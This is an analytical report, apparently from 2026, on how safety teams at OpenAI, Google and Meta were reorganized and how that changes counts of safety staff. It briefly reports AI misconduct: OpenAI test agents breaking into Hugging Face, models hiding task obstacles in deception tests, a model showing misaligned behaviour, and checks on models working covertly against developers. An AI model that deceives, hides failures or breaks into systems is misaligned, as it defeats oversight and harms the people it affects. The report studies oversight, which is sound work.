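Model Policy stayed in Safety Systems when Model Behavior moved to Post-Training. OpenAI's job posting still placed it there in August 2026, a month after the company merged its safety teams into research. But the team's stated priorities had changed. In July 2025, the posting listed misinformation and answers about health among the main areas. A year later, it listed catastrophic risk, mental health, teen safety and multimodal safety, which covers images and audio as well as text. A count of safety staff limited to work on catastrophic risks might have excluded the team in 2025 and included part of it in 2026, even if OpenAI had hired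 no one.

### Three tasks, before and after the move

Three hypothetical employees did the same work throughout 2025. Two were on the Model Behavior team, where one tuned the tone of ChatGPT's answers and the other built tests for deception. The third, on the Model Policy team, wrote the self-harm policy. The tone researcher spent one day a week on sycophancy and four on warmth, humor and length.

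Assume that sycophancy counts as safety and the rest of tone doesn't, that Model Behavior belonged to an alignment department before the move, and that Post-Training is not a safety unit. The three would then count like this before and after the move:

| Task | Unit count | Role count | Effort count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning tone | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0.2, then 0.2 |
| Writing a self-harm policy | 1, then 1 | 1, then 1 | 1.0, then 1.0 |
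| Building a deception test | 1, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 1.0, then 1.0 |
| Total | 3, then 1 | 2, then 2 | 2.2, then 2.2 |

Whether the unit count falls by two depends on where Model Behavior was in the organization before August 2025. A job board's summary of OpenAI's older posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Behavior*, puts the team in an "Alignment division", while the August 2025 posting lists it under "Research". If OpenAI had already taken the team out of alignment, the unit count was 1 before and after the move, and the drop had happened earlier with little or no public notice.

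Job listings are an unreliable guide to this. OpenAI advertised its *Product Manager, Safety Measurement* role under Product Management but described the team as Safety Systems. In its listing for *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training*, OpenAI included making models "safe, efficient, and reliable" in the team's task. A generous count could include all of Post-Training on that basis, and would then show no fall.

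The deception test has the strongest claim to be safety work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists misleading users as a type of alignment failure, including when a model hides an obstacle that stopped it from finishing a task. For example, a test might give an agent 200 files to check, half of which cannot be opened, and record whether the agent reports the problem. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes similar work by its alignment researchers, who train models to report their own shortcomings after giving an answer. If the test builder had worked on that team, the move would not have changed any of her entries in the table. Yet until May 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block launches, so by that standard her work had less influence on releases than a routine test for misuse.

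Writing the self-harm policy is safety work under most definitions. But Kokotajlo's 2024 estimate covered only AGI safety, so it would probably have excluded both the policy writer and the tone researcher.

Tone is the most disputed of the three. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in late 2026, it removed or cut back principles such as kindness and loving humanity and described the change as deleting style guidance. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that these principles are more than style. If he is right, the tone researcher's work on warmth may be safety work too. Her entry in the role count would rise from 0 to 1 and her effort from 0.2 to as much as 1.0, which would bring both totals to 3. The same change could be justified by OpenAI's promise in May 2025 to treat personality as a possible reason to block a launch. The role count could have gone up in May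 and the unit count down in August, even though all three employees did the same work all year.

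## OpenAI's safety and preparedness reorganization of 2026

OpenAI's Safety Systems department, which kept the Model Policy team, got a new head and a new reporting line in July 2026. A few weeks later, the company reorganized its Preparedness team, which started the dispute over whether that team still exists.

### Safety Systems and Preparedness before July

Safety Systems and Preparedness both date from 2023. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down that July. The company gave up looking for a successor and replaced his division with Superalignment, Safety Systems and Preparedness, according to TechYes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), citing The Information. Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, and Preparedness assessed the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

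Johannes Heidecke joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over Safety Systems in 2024, when Lilian Weng left to help found the rival Thinking Machines Lab. His work included preparedness evaluations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). OpenAI's July 2026 survey answer also put Preparedness under Safety Systems and Alignment, so the Preparedness team was probably in or close to Heidecke's department, but it is unclear whether its head reported to him.

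OpenAI's Preparedness team changed leaders often. Aleksander Mądry, who set it up, moved to a different research job in 2024, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led it later, had stepped down by about April 2025. OpenAI then told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that preparedness work was already spread across several teams. Its spokesperson said Sandhini Agarwal, who led an internal Safety Advisory Group, made all the decisions about which safeguards were necessary. A former employee told the newsletter that, even from inside the company, they "could never really tell what we had promised".

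In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He may have taken over a single team or people spread across several, and he had about five months to change that arrangement. The arrangement matters to the later dispute because OpenAI could hardly have broken up a team if its people had never been in one place.

### The July merger

In early July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, already a vice president of research and the head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Zeff (2026) described the memo in *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*, a report for Wired, and added that Heidecke had told staff that week he was leaving.

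Chen's main reason was speed. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and had much shorter release cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. He told Zeff that he wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. For example, a tester who first sees a model ten days before its launch can ask for a filter or a delay, but one who is involved while researchers are still choosing the training tasks can ask them to drop a task that rewards the model for hiding its mistakes.

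The Next Web cited critics who think that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Both Chen and the critics could be right, because safety testers might gain influence in the early months of development and lose some in the last week before launch. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 a few days earlier and acknowledged that it showed concerning kinds of misaligned behavior compared with previous models. Chen could cite that behavior as a reason to involve safety staff sooner, while the critics could cite it as a reason to let safety staff stop a launch.

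How much the reporting line changed depends on who the safety teams reported to before. SiliconSnark's *Sam Altman Delegated AI Safety to Go Build Datacenters* (2026) reported that they were under Chen as early as March. This is weak evidence, because SiliconSnark is a satirical newsletter and gets Chen's title wrong. If this is correct, the safety teams were under the research chief for more than three months before the merger, and the July change added a manager between him and the head of Safety Systems.

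Reports also differed on what happened to Heidecke's job. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* said OpenAI was replacing the role with an executive in charge of both research and safety. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor. By mid-August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", without "interim", which could reflect a promotion or just be shorthand.

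The merger changed the number of safety staff little. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Heidecke, Agarwal, Joshua Achiam (the chief futurist) and Chloé Bakalar (the head of ethics) left. A count of safety roles would fall by two if it covered only people working on the safety of models, and by four if it also covered ethics and research on AI's effects on society. Glaese would have been in most counts as head of alignment, but she would no longer qualify if she now spends most of her week managing other research, even though her new title includes "safety".

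The merger was not a response to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a company that hosts AI models. Heidecke left a few weeks before OpenAI confirmed what its agents had done (Fortune, 2026). The change to Preparedness came afterwards.

### The dispute over Preparedness

On August 18, TNW added OpenAI's denial to its own article about the Financial Times report. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* also carried it. The two accounts compare like this:

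| Point | Press accounts that followed the Financial Times | OpenAI's account | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the team exists | Disbanded at the end of July | "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" | Yes |
| Who does the work | Senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber | Research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement | No |
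| Whom those people answer to | Nobody named | Saachi Jain | Partly |
| What happened to the head | Scandinaro stayed but moved to work on self-improving AI | A single change of leadership | No |
| Why | Streamlining before a stock market listing | "Streamlining" was the company's own word | No |

Both sides therefore agree that several people now share the work Scandinaro used to run. He may be one of OpenAI's three research leaders, since his new subject matches the third area, but the spokesperson named only Jain.

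TNW originally reported that senior people "inside the teams shipping the product" would make the decisions. OpenAI replied that all of them report to the head of safety, which is hard to reconcile with TNW's account. However, a cyber specialist could work with a product team every day and still report to Jain. In that case, TNW's concern about product managers controlling the assessments would be weaker than it first seemed.

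TNW also objected that no single team now had the whole picture, and OpenAI's reply only partly addresses this. The cyber lead might find that a model falls just short of the level that would require stronger safeguards, and the self-improvement lead might find the same in her area. Each result may be tolerable alone, but a model close to both thresholds could be more dangerous than either result suggests. Scandinaro would have been the obvious person to consider the two results together. Now Jain would have to do it, while also running the rest of Safety Systems.

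Neither account is easy to check. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a reason to play down the loss of a team working on catastrophic risks. TNW admitted that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI replied.

At least one public database already repeats the disputed claim that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organization's monitor of AI incidents, records the claim as fact. A researcher who used such entries to list closed safety teams would include Preparedness without learning that OpenAI denies dissolving it.

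### What it takes for a team to exist

A team usually has a name, a manager, members, a budget and a mandate. A team that judges whether a model is too dangerous arguably also needs the right to object to the model's release. Preparedness clearly has some of these, but there is too little public evidence to tell whether it has others.

The Preparedness name survives, since OpenAI's spokesperson used it in the denial. It is less clear whether the team has a manager. Jain oversees the people who lead the work, but she has many other responsibilities, and OpenAI has not named anyone whose whole job is to run Preparedness. The team seems to have lost its dedicated head in July.

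The team presumably still has members, because nobody appears to have lost a job, but OpenAI did not say how many there are or whether they still meet as a group, share projects or think of themselves as one team. Staff who test for biological risks and staff who test for cyberattacks could have the same job titles as before but work in different parts of the company and rarely speak to each other.

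Having its own budget may be too strict a test of whether an OpenAI research group counts as a team. Greg Brockman, the president, said in September that Chen or Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, decides where research compute goes, according to Exame's *'Precisamos levar os riscos a sério'* (2026). He called dividing up compute the company's hardest problem. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that researchers have to apply to top executives for computing "credits". Preparedness could therefore have had no fixed budget even when everyone agreed it was a team.

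The mandate is easier to find, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still commits the company to assessing severe risks. OpenAI acted on such an assessment in early August, soon after the reported closure, when it slowed work on its next model because of cyber capabilities around the level it calls critical. The slowdown is good evidence that someone at OpenAI was still assessing these risks, but TNW noted that the company hadn't disclosed who made the decision, so the evidence that a team did the work is weak.

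The clearest power to object to a release belongs to people outside the team. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, leads a four-person panel that can halt a release it finds unsafe, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the panel's concerns extend well beyond existential risks. The panel depends on staff to find problems and report them. An evaluator who can write to Kolter directly is in a stronger position than one who must first persuade Jain and then Glaese, though neither evaluator can stop a launch alone. Whether Preparedness staff could write to him directly, before or after July, isn't public.

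The choice of test can make the same people count as a full team or as no team at all. Suppose Preparedness had 12 members in June, five working on biology and chemistry, four on cybersecurity and three on self-improvement. All 12 stayed and kept the same tasks. They would then count like this:

| What the counter looks for | June | August, if the Financial Times is right | August, if OpenAI is right |
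|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in a unit called Preparedness | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Staff in a preparedness unit with a full-time head | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| People who mainly assess catastrophic risks, in any unit | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A total for all of OpenAI's safety teams may not change in either case. If the existing teams that took over the work were also in Safety Systems, the 12 would be listed under those teams instead, and the total would fall only by the number who went to teams not counted as safety teams. A count limited to safety teams independent of research would have excluded all 12 from early July, when the whole department moved under Glaese, before anyone on the team had changed jobs.

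### How much compute moved to safety

In September 2026, Chen told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had shifted 5% to 10% of its computing resources from training to safety work, including monitoring. He also said the company now monitored all its training runs as well as its released models. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized the interview, gives no figure for how much compute safety work had before the shift and names no kind of safety work other than monitoring.

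The figure gives the size of the increase, but the total is unknown without a starting level. If safety work used 2% of OpenAI's compute before, it would now use 7% to 12%, and if it used 10%, it would now use 15% to 20%. The percentages could also refer to either all of OpenAI's compute or only its training compute. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute and used 60 for training, the increase would be 5 to 10 units under the first reading and 3 to 6 under the second. The summary's wording fits the first reading better.

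Chen had described OpenAI's compute in other terms that February, saying that long-term, foundational research used most of it. He didn't separate out safety. That research probably already included some alignment work, so the two statements can't be combined to calculate safety's share.

Monitoring may have used most of the reallocated compute. OpenAI said in August that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to compute needs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If that means 20% on top of each monitored run, runs that use 25 to 50 units would need another 5 to 10 for monitoring. That would account for the entire shift, even if alignment researchers got no additional compute for their experiments.

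Monitoring is a real safety measure, and by some accounts OpenAI needed it badly. According to Newsroom America, the New York Times reported that employees had warned Brockman and other executives, months before the Hugging Face incident, that the company was not properly monitoring its models during training. At the time, Heidecke still ran Safety Systems and the merger had not happened, so the older structure had not fixed the problem either. But the 2026 shift should not be counted toward the Superalignment pledge of 20% of compute, because watching current agents for signs of a break-in does not seem to be the work that pledge was meant to fund.

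### Dismissals and outside assessors

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company cited a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said he was given only one reason, and only verbally, which was how he had communicated with METR.

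Korbak believed he was really fired because he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI denied that it had fired anyone for raising concerns. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that the company accused the three of passing on sensitive information without following the proper procedures. A research manager at OpenAI wrote that he fully agreed with their recommendations on keeping models' reasoning open to inspection. His agreement doesn't settle which side is right, because an employer can agree with an employee's warning and still fire him over how he handled information.

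The three made their case in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on October 8. They had been close to the most serious safety failure of the year, and they worried that the firings would discourage colleagues from speaking up. A right to object is less useful if employees think they could be fired for using it, even when the company had other grounds for the dismissals. Their exit also reduces OpenAI's safety headcount by three under nearly any counting method.

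David Robinson resigned at about the same time and criticized the company's attitude to risk in an essay for The Atlantic. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* called him the head of OpenAI's safety department, which conflicts with Jain's title. The Russian word in the headline can mean either safety or security, so the headline is not enough evidence to count him as a second head of safety.

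On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Korbak had feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but at least formally it did the opposite. OpenAI offered the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on the evaluation, including source code, training data and unreleased versions of models. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

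Apollo is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will check whether training gave models a reason to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch models that did. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. If all six work full time, they will do two person-years of safety work at OpenAI that a count of its employees would not include.

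## Google's responsible-AI and safety mergers

Google is a much larger company than OpenAI, and its safety staff have worked in several divisions. Some belonged to Google Research, some to the AI laboratory DeepMind, and some to global affairs, the division that handles public policy and lobbying. From 2021 onward, Google repeatedly merged these teams or moved them between divisions:

| Date | Old name | New name | New parent |
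|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ethical AI and other responsible-AI teams | A center of expertise in responsible AI, later Responsible AI and Human-Centered Technology | Google Research |
| April 2023 | Google Brain; DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google |
| January 2024 | Responsible Innovation (RESIN) | Trust and Safety for about 90% of the staff, RESIN for the rest | Trust and Safety, within global affairs |
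| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | Not announced | Google DeepMind |
| 2024 | Alignment; Scalable Alignment | AGI Safety and Alignment, part of a new AI Safety and Alignment organization | Google DeepMind |
| September 2026 (planned) | AI responsibility team | Not announced | Global affairs |

### From Ethical AI to the 2023 merger

The Ethical AI group, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, studied bias and other social harms of AI. In February 2021, Google centralized its responsible-AI teams, as Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*. Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, took charge of the resulting center of expertise. According to the newsletter article *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, the change came amid an uproar over the dismissal of Gebru and Mitchell. (Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.)

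Google assembled Croak's center from several existing teams, so it was probably larger than the Ethical AI group from the start. Comparing their sizes would show growth, even though the company had just lost two of its best-known AI ethics researchers.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Brain, the AI team in Google Research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that this would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI", as Alba and Love (2023) reported. Google announced that Responsible AI would remain in Google Research, which would now report to James Manyika along with his existing teams on technology and society. Brain's model builders had shared a division with the responsible-AI researchers until the merger moved Brain out of it.

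### How Google split RESIN

Google's Responsible Innovation team, RESIN, reviewed internal projects against the company's AI principles, which at the time ruled out uses such as weapons. Jen Gennai, who founded and led the team, had helped write the principles.

In January 2024, Wired, citing four people familiar with the changes, reported that RESIN had lost its leader and that Google was restructuring it. RESIN was then in the office of compliance and integrity, inside global affairs, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which reproduces the opening of Wired's report. About 90% of the team moved to Trust and Safety, and 10% stayed in RESIN. BTW Media reported that Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left RESIN the same month as Gennai.

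The staff who moved got new managers but stayed in the same division, because Trust and Safety was also part of global affairs, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Best of AI, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, puts RESIN at about 30 people. If that is right, about 27 moved and three stayed. RESIN's headcount would then fall by 90%, while the number of people reviewing AI projects across global affairs might fall only by the number who left the division.

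RESIN had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before, including one of Bard, the chatbot Google later renamed Gemini. With 30 people, that is about one review per person every three weeks. Three people would each have to complete more than three a week to match that pace, so either Trust and Safety took over most of the reviews or Google did fewer of them.

Google gave few details about what the change would mean. According to Sumability's *Google Restructures AI Ethics Team, Future Uncertain*, a machine-written summary, a spokesperson said the change brought "responsible innovation work to the center of trust and safety efforts" and would strengthen it. Some employees had not heard who would review future projects.

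### Pichai's memo of April 2024

Three months later, Pichai announced more moves in a memo to staff, *Building for our AI future*. The Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved "other responsibility teams" into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in AI testing. Those teams probably included most of RESIN, given the timing and the destination.

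Pichai's other reason for the moves was to make responsibility and accountability clearer at every level. In the same announcement, he moved the remaining Google Research teams that built AI models into DeepMind. SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024) explained that the responsible-AI staff could work more effectively with the people who designed and built the models. Google's own merger had separated the two groups a year earlier.

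The memo divided responsibility work roughly by stage. It moved researchers who studied models to DeepMind, which trained them, and staff who checked products to Trust and Safety, which policed them. This division makes sense for problems that come from either the model or the product, but some come from both. For example, a model's slightly overconfident medical answers might do little harm in a research demonstration but a lot in a search engine. Someone would then have to combine the findings of DeepMind and Trust and Safety, much as at OpenAI after the change to Preparedness.

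### What the transfers do to an outside count

DeepMind's safety and responsibility staff can grow on the day of a transfer while Google's total stays the same. Suppose that in early 2024 DeepMind had 100 such staff, Google Research had 60 and global affairs had 40. All of these numbers are invented, but the 90 people who leave DeepMind in the last row match the reported size of the team Google planned to move in 2026. If nobody joined or left the company, the count would go like this:

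| | DeepMind | Google Research | Global affairs | All of Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2024 transfer | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| After it | 160 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| After the planned 2026 transfer | 70 | 0 | 130 | 200 |

An outsider who counted only DeepMind would report growth of 60% and then a cut of more than half. One who counted both research divisions but left out global affairs as a policy department would report no change in 2024 and the same cut in 2026. Only the Google-wide count shows how the number of people changed, and it is the hardest for an outsider to make because it requires finding every relevant team in the company.

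A safety share, meaning safety staff as a percentage of all staff, can also fall when a merger adds other employees, even if no safety researcher leaves or changes jobs. In October 2024, Pichai told employees in a note published by Google that the team behind the Gemini app would join DeepMind (Pichai (2024), in *The AI opportunity*). AI News (2024) reported that he expected the move to speed up deployment of new models and make post-training more efficient. If DeepMind had 4,000 employees, 160 of them in safety, and the app team added 1,000 more with none in safety, the safety share would drop from 4% to 3.2%.

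### The AGI safety team's own figures

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016, and that team has published more about its size than most. Its current form grew out of two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. By August 2024 it had become AGI Safety and Alignment. One part did alignment research, and another, Frontier Safety, tested for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks.

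The team belonged to Anca Dragan's AI Safety and Alignment organization. It also included Gemini Safety, which did safety training for the current Gemini models, and Voices of All in Alignment, which worked on alignment with differing values and viewpoints.

In August 2024, the AGI safety team reported that it had grown by 39% the previous year and by 37% so far that year. When asked for a headcount, a team member said that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on how one defined the team. That range excluded people working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail), so it covered only part of Dragan's organization. The team did not sharply separate its own work from Gemini Safety's.

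If the team had 30 people in August 2024, then going by these figures it had about 22 at the start of that year and 16 at the start of 2023. If it had 50, the earlier numbers were about 36 and 26. Either way, it nearly doubled in 20 months but added only 14 to 24 people.

The team did not separate new hires from transfers, so some of the newcomers may have come from elsewhere in Google. Frontier Safety was a new part of the team, and one of the team's leaders, Allan Dafoe, also had a separate governance team whose members could have joined. A few transfers make a large difference in a group this small. If the team grew from 22 to 30 and four of the eight newcomers were transfers, outside hiring accounted for growth of 18%, not 37%. Google has not published a list of transfers, so outsiders cannot exclude them from the growth rate.

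The April 2024 transfer from Google Research probably doesn't explain much of the growth, because the transferred teams mostly worked on responsible AI, which the team's range largely left out. The team member calculated the growth rates using a single, admittedly arbitrary boundary, and expected other boundaries to give similar results. This is some evidence that the growth didn't come simply from the team redefining itself, although it doesn't rule out people moving across a fixed boundary.

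The team's later accounts describe its work more than its size. In early 2025, it wrote that its biggest shortage by far was people and that no project was held back by a lack of compute. Superalignment's members described the opposite at OpenAI. The Google team was recruiting at the time, so it had a reason to sound well supplied with compute. Over the previous year, about ten of its members had also supervised some 50 outside researchers, who would not appear in a count of Google's staff.

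Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, gave no headcount, but they wrote that their AGI safety team did much of Google's frontier safety work in 2024 and that by July 2026 the work was "spread across a huge number of teams across Google". Partner teams had developed some of the tests for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If 15 people on the AGI safety team did this work in both years and 40 people elsewhere in Google had since joined in (both numbers are invented), the team's headcount would not change, but the number of safety roles across Google could rise by as many as 40.

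The team's tasks changed too. Its members had mostly avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. They then began working closely with the Gemini teams to get their methods into released models, partly because they thought current models had become similar enough to the future ones they worried about. This change would not affect most counts of safety staff, although it might lower a count limited to long-term alignment research.

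### The planned transfer out of DeepMind in 2026

In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since before the merger with Brain, stepped down as chief executive and became its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while". DeepMind's safety staff kept the same team names and tasks, but a different executive was now at the top of their reporting line.

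Later that month, the press reported a plan to move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, roughly 90 people, to global affairs in early September. Darth Sahara (2026), writing for the Russian technology site iXBT, reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that the team assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. Assessing such risks goes well beyond what "responsible AI" usually means, so a researcher who used team names to count staff working on catastrophic risks could easily leave out the whole team.

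The responsibility team was about two to three times as large as the AGI safety team had been in 2024, so the move could remove a large share of the safety staff counted at DeepMind. Some of the 90 people may have come from Google Research in 2024. If so, they would be changing parent organization for the second time in two and a half years, and their moves would have first raised and then lowered DeepMind's count.

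Staff worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, adds that staff feared losing access. The two accounts may well share a source, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Google said the team's remit, access and headcount would stay the same, as Darth Sahara reported.

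### Closeness to models and review of products

Google's reasons for the 2024 and 2026 transfers are hard to fully reconcile. If a team in global affairs can test Gemini as well as a team in DeepMind can, the 2024 transfer offered less than Pichai suggested, but if being inside DeepMind helps, the 90 people in the responsibility team could lose some of that benefit. Google could answer that by 2026 access depended less on where a team sat in the company, since its Frontier Safety Framework already involved teams across Google. That is plausible, but a written process usually works best for planned tests, and an evaluator who sits near the model's developers may hear about a new capability before anyone has scheduled a test for it.

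The AGI safety team provides the best evidence that working close to model developers helps safety researchers. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team helped deploy probes for Gemini to detect misuse. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. They are complicated to install because they touch many parts of the systems that run the model, so the team had to start long before Google needed them. Researchers outside the company would have found this nearly impossible. But the AGI safety team was part of DeepMind before any of these mergers, so its success doesn't show that the responsible-AI staff gained as much by moving there.

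The transfer's effect on independence is also less clear than the staff's worries suggest, because it would replace one conflict of interest with another. Managers in global affairs don't have to finish Gemini on time, as DeepMind's managers do, so an evaluator there might find it easier to argue for a delay. But they may be telling lawmakers in the same month that Gemini is safe, which would give them a reason to prefer a mild finding. Which conflict is worse probably depends on whether the evaluator can take her result to someone above both divisions.

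RESIN's supporters worried instead about products. Before 2024, a team with its own name and leader was responsible for checking projects against Google's principles, and any employee with doubts about a product knew where to take them. After the split, some employees wondered whether the company could still develop AI responsibly, as Pichai had just promised them. Google had moved most of the reviewers to a department with many other duties, where reviews would compete with more urgent work such as removing abusive content.

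Google (2026) says that experts still review its AI launches against responsibility standards, and that it expands products gradually across languages and regions to leave time for safety work. This is evidence that product review continued after RESIN's breakup, but it is the company's own description and doesn't show how often reviewers have changed or stopped a launch. The 500 reviews in RESIN's last full year don't show this either, since a team can complete 500 reviews and approve nearly everything. The number of launches that reviewers delayed or changed, before and after 2024, would be much better evidence than the size of either team.

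## Meta's responsible-AI team and its successors

Google moved most of its responsible-AI staff as teams, but Meta broke up two teams and spread their members among other groups. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, which looked for social harms in all kinds of products. In November 2023 it dispersed Responsible AI, which worked on problems such as bias in the company's AI models. Their similar names make them easy to mistake for one team.

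### Responsible Innovation

Margaret Stewart, a Meta vice president, set up Responsible Innovation in 2018. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) reports that by 2022 the team had about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others. Stewart wrote that it existed to help others at the company "proactively surface and address potential harms to society in all that we build". Its members consulted outside privacy specialists, academics and users about new products and updates. The team advised Facebook Dating not to let people filter potential partners by race, according to PC Gamer, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the first to report the team's closure.

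The team's leader, Zvika Krieger, had left earlier that year (Engadget, *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society'*). Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals but thought several issue-specific teams would work better than one general team (GamesIndustry.biz, *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*). A spokesman said most members would do similar watchdog work elsewhere in the company, although Meta didn't guarantee them jobs (CNET, *Meta Disbands Team Studying Potential Negative Impacts of Facebook, Instagram*).

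Specialist teams could miss a problem like the race filter, even though they may well know their subjects better than generalists do. A child safety team would have little reason to object to it, and so would a privacy team, since people on a dating app choose what to disclose. An anti-discrimination team would probably object, if Meta had set one up and the Dating staff thought to ask it.

*Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that Meta said, six months after the closure, that most of the former members were still at the company and worked directly with product teams. This supports the part of Meta's statement about jobs, but it doesn't establish that the people who stayed were still looking for harms.

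### Responsible AI before the breakup

The Responsible AI team started in 2020 with 30 people, grew to nearly 40, and had shrunk to an estimated 25 by October 2023, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*, which relays a Business Insider report. The Daily Upside's *Meta Stamps Out its Responsible AI Team* also cites Business Insider but says the headcount had halved. A drop from 40 to 25 is 38%, so "halved" is probably loose wording.

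Much of the decline seems to date from a 2022 reorganization, when Meta split up its central AI division. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, thought the central structure had made it hard to turn research into products. Responsible AI moved to Social Impact, a group that builds tools to help nonprofits use Meta's platforms, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Staff reductions followed. But Meta told Bove that it had decentralized Responsible AI that year and integrated the staff more closely with product design groups, so some of the roughly 15 missing people may have changed teams without leaving Meta.

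The team's work also changed while it still had its name. An insider told Business Insider that the question had become how "we make sure we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who ran Meta's AI group until 2022, said the shift toward compliance began that year under Esteban Arcaute, the team's technical lead. Pesenti called the shift "reasonable". The team published more than 20 system cards, which at Meta, unlike at OpenAI, explain how Facebook and Instagram recommend content. Some insiders thought the cards had taken too long.

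Compliance work can prevent harm where a law covers it. But a researcher who once searched for any bias in a recommendation system could switch to documenting only what regulators require. All three counts of safety staff would probably still include her, even if nobody at the company was still looking for biases that are harmful but legal.

### The breakup of November 2023

On November 18, 2023, The Information, citing an internal post, reported that Meta had split the team. The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure* relays the report that most members would join the generative AI group and others would go to AI infrastructure. Meta confirmed the moves to Reuters the same day but gave no numbers.

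*Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* (Kaur, 2023) reports that Meta wanted to bring the team's members closer to developing its core products and technologies. Meta said that those in generative AI would "continue to support relevant cross-Meta efforts on responsible AI development and use".

Meta's promise is loose, since a former member could keep it by advising other teams for one day a month or by supporting such efforts full time. The combined effort of all 25 could therefore range from a little over one full-time worker, if each gave one day a month, to 25. In both cases, a count of people in safety units would fall by 25, assuming that neither of the receiving groups was a safety unit.

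### How an outsider could test the promise

Job titles are the easiest evidence to collect, from professional profiles and job advertisements. If 15 of the 25 still had "responsible AI" or "fairness" in their titles a year later, Meta's promise would look more credible, although people can keep their titles after their work changes. Stronger evidence is whether the generative AI group advertises for another fairness engineer when one leaves or lets the job lapse.

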